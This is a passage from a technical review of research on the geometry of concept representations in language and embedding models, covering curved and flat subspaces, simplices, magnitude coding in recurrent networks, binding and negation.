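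These assumptions don't explain why a curve bends more than its loop requires. The paper's explanation is that bending lets a weighted sum answer more questions. Suppose a model stores a position z between 0 and 1 along a straight line. A weighted sum with a cut-off can separate low values from high ones but can't pick out the middle. If the model also stores z² as a second coordinate, the line becomes a curve. The sum z − z² is highest at z = 0.5, so a cut-off on it selects the middle. This benefit is plausible, but the experiments don't test whether it is why training produces curves.

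The loops match simple distances only after PCA reduces the embeddings to a few components, and the discarded components often have clear structure. Days and months in Mistral also bend into a third component, which a two-dimensional plot leaves out. The inputs varied in only one respect, so the results don't show that dates occupy the same subspace in ordinary texts.

### Categories as the corners of a simplex

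Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* that the K values of a category form a simplex, a shape with K corners that spans K − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. Their argument roughly requires that the model can give the K values any set of probabilities. The log-odds between two values depend linearly on the final hidden state, so K − 1 independent odds require K − 1 independent directions.

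Days on a circle would not meet this condition. In a plane, neighbouring days always get the two highest scores, so no weighted sum could favour Monday and Thursday over all the others. The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues build simplices from output vectors, while the circles appear in hidden states at earlier layers.

Park et al. tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. But finding a simplex is weak evidence, since almost any K vectors form one if the space has enough dimensions. Seven random vectors with 4,096 coordinates form a six-dimensional simplex, while seven points that fit in a plane would be much harder to explain by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same objection about the more complex shapes that the theory builds from simplices.

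### Symbols stored by size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the concepts have no subspaces of their own. The researchers trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. A recurrent network updates a single hidden state as it reads, so its final state must hold every symbol and its position.

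A simplified version with two symbols shows how small networks do this. A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the hidden state is the first symbol's vector plus one tenth of the second's.

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The larger coordinate gives the first symbol, and subtracting that symbol's vector reveals the second. A network can therefore output the symbols one at a time, removing each as it goes. But the four states lie on a straight line in the order shown, so the second symbol alternates between A and B along the line. No linear cut-off identifies the second symbol correctly for more than three of the four sequences.

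Changing the second symbol from A to B still adds (−0.1, 0.1) in every case. So the hidden state is a sum of components with constant displacements, but no linear readout can recover the second symbol. The second symbol also has no subspace separate from the first symbol's, because the two displacements differ only in length.

Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of changing symbols in the trained networks. They replaced the values in a separate subspace for each position, replaced the values in a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each method produced the intended sequence.

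| Coordinates in hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Scaled differences work at every network size, including those where separate subspaces also work, so their success alone doesn't show that a network stores position by magnitude. The stronger evidence is that both subspace methods fail in the two smallest networks, which still repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. A likely cause is lack of space, since giving each symbol its own direction at each position would take 270 directions, with up to nine active at once. Csordás and colleagues did not check whether transformers, the kind of network behind current language and embedding models, store position by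 magnitude.

### Flat and curved shapes compared

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares flat and curved shapes by using them to steer language models. It covers six concepts (animals, countries, plants, vehicles, days and years), ten methods and four models. Each method fits a shape to hidden states from just before a sentence names an example of the concept, such as an animal. The researchers then draw random points from the shape and mix them into the hidden state while the model responds to an unrelated request.

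Another language model marks the responses on whether they mention the concept, read fluently, follow the request, and cover a range of the concept's values. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four marks and runs from 0 to 2. The table gives scores for days of the week. The flat subspaces are affine and pass through the concept's mean instead of the origin. The curve is a smooth loop through the mean hidden states for the seven days.

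| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference of means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Flat subspaces (five methods) | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Instruction to mention the concept | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve clearly beats the flat subspaces only in Gemma, and in Llama it does slightly worse. It requires values with a natural order, so the researchers could not apply it to animals or countries. These results can't show whether the days lie on a circle, because a plane that contains the circle also contains every day. The benchmark doesn't check whether a point near Tuesday makes the model write about Tuesday.

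Single directions score low partly because they have too few dimensions and partly because they lack an offset, which matters a great deal. In Gemma 3 1B, the flat subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59 on average over all concepts, while the two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Random points around the concept's mean, with no preferred directions, scored 1.39. In the other models, these random points did much worse, so the directions matter there too.

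### When one concept's effect depends on another

If an embedding is a sum of components, changing one concept shifts it by the same vector whatever the other concepts are. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested something similar on hidden states in 23 language models. For about 1,000 words, they compared the word's hidden state in a neutral prompt with its hidden state in prompts about, for instance, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The first principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance in these shifts, and they conclude that no single vector describes them.

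However, PCA normally centres the displacements, so this figure leaves out the part they share. By another measure, the displacements typically lay 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction (cosines of about 0.8 to 0.65). The context therefore adds a large shared displacement plus a part specific to each word. The displacements of abstract words lay further from the average direction than those of concrete words, so the specific part is not just noise.

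A sum of components cannot represent which property belongs to which object. "Red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" both add up to red + blue + cube + sphere, so they would have the same embedding. Multiplying each object's colour and shape before adding can distinguish them. If red and cube count as +1 and blue and sphere as −1, each object in the first scene has a product of +1 and each object in the second has a product of −1, so the totals are 2 and −2.

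In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied this problem, called binding, in CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. Earlier work had shown that CLIP often fails to match an image to the caption with the right combinations. Its text embeddings nevertheless record those combinations. Sums of vectors for whole objects, such as "red cube", explain 92% of the variance in embeddings of two-object captions, compared with 84% for sums of separate colour and shape vectors.

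After the researchers subtracted the separate colour and shape vectors from the text embeddings, linear probes still identified the objects 99% of the time, but their accuracy for colours and shapes fell from 100% to 6%. Identifying an object also identifies its colour, so the embeddings still contain the colour information, but a linear probe trained on colour alone can no longer recover it. Something similar happens to sentiment after linear erasure.

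Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP fails to match images and captions because its object vectors follow no simple rule that extends to new combinations. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of colours and shapes. For scenes made of unseen objects, probes could usually recover the colours and shapes from the predicted embeddings, but with image embeddings they never identified more than 20% of the objects.

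This limit is not inherent to single vectors. The researchers also trained their own pairs of encoders, with 512-coordinate embeddings, on artificial scenes. When training covered 40% of 125,000 possible objects, the models recognised unseen objects almost perfectly. A formula that only summed concept vectors could not reproduce this ability, but one that also included their products could. Each product adds a direction for a particular combination of concepts, so a linear probe can still read the result.

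### Negation, and texts represented by subspaces

Negation is also hard to express by adding and subtracting vectors. Subtracting the vector for "on a boat" from a query favours the texts least similar to "on a boat", even though the user only wanted to exclude texts about boats.

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing each text by a subspace instead of a single vector. These subspaces differ from concept subspaces, which many texts share. For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are perpendicular directions for a man fishing on a boat, a man on a boat who isn't fishing, and a man fishing from the shore. "Man on a boat" is then the plane of x₁ and x₂, and "man fishing" is the plane of x₁ and x₃. Negation gives everything perpendicular to a subspace, so "not on a boat" is the line along x₃. "And"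 gives the overlap of two subspaces, so "fishing and not on a boat" is also the line along x₃.

For each text, the model produces a matrix P that projects onto the text's subspace, and I − P represents the text's negation. Moreira and colleagues trained it on about 550,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On new pairs, it was about as accurate as a classifier that uses ordinary embeddings (85.8% against 85.7%).

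The difference appeared on 600 combined statements, such as one statement joined to the negation of another. Each score is the chance that a true combined statement ranks above a false one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Subspaces | 95–97% | 90–96% |

The researchers embedded the two statements separately, averaged the vectors for "and", subtracted one from the other for "not", and gave the result to a classifier trained only on embeddings of whole sentences. The low scores show that subtraction is a poor substitute for negation. Because the researchers did not embed sentences containing "not" with the ordinary models, a text embedding might still be able to represent a negated sentence. Moreira and colleagues, however, cite other benchmarks on which ordinary embedding search handles negation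 badly.

For search, the system flattens each text's matrix into one long vector and compares these vectors by dot product. A 128-by-128 matrix gives a vector of 16,384 numbers. If a text's subspace is the line along a unit vector x, each number is the product of two coordinates of x. The proposal still uses a single vector per text, but the entries are built from products like those that solve the binding problem.

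### Which claims the findings refute

| Finding | Kind of vector | A single direction | A small flat subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months on circles | Hidden states | Refuted | Not refuted: two or three dimensions |
| Numbers on a spiral | Hidden states | Refuted, though a linear readout exists | Not refuted: nine dimensions or fewer |
| Dates and colours on loops | Text embeddings | Refuted | Not tested |
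| Categories as simplices | Output vectors | Refuted for three or more values, if the theory holds | Not refuted: K − 1 dimensions |
| Symbols stored by size | Hidden states of small recurrent networks | Refuted | Refuted: positions share one subspace |
| Binding | Text and image embeddings | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Negation | Text embeddings | Not refuted | Not refuted |

A plain sum of colour and shape vectors cannot represent which colour belongs to which shape, and the negation results rule out subtraction as a general way to express "not". A particular concept could still have a direction or a subspace.

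None of these results refutes the idea that a concept occupies a small flat subspace in text embeddings. The result that comes closest is that hiding gender from a neural network required removing most of BERT's dimensions, partly because gender is correlated with profession. Dates and colours, which form loops, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could embed many sentences that mention each date, average the embeddings for each date to remove other differences, and count the dimensions the averages occupy.
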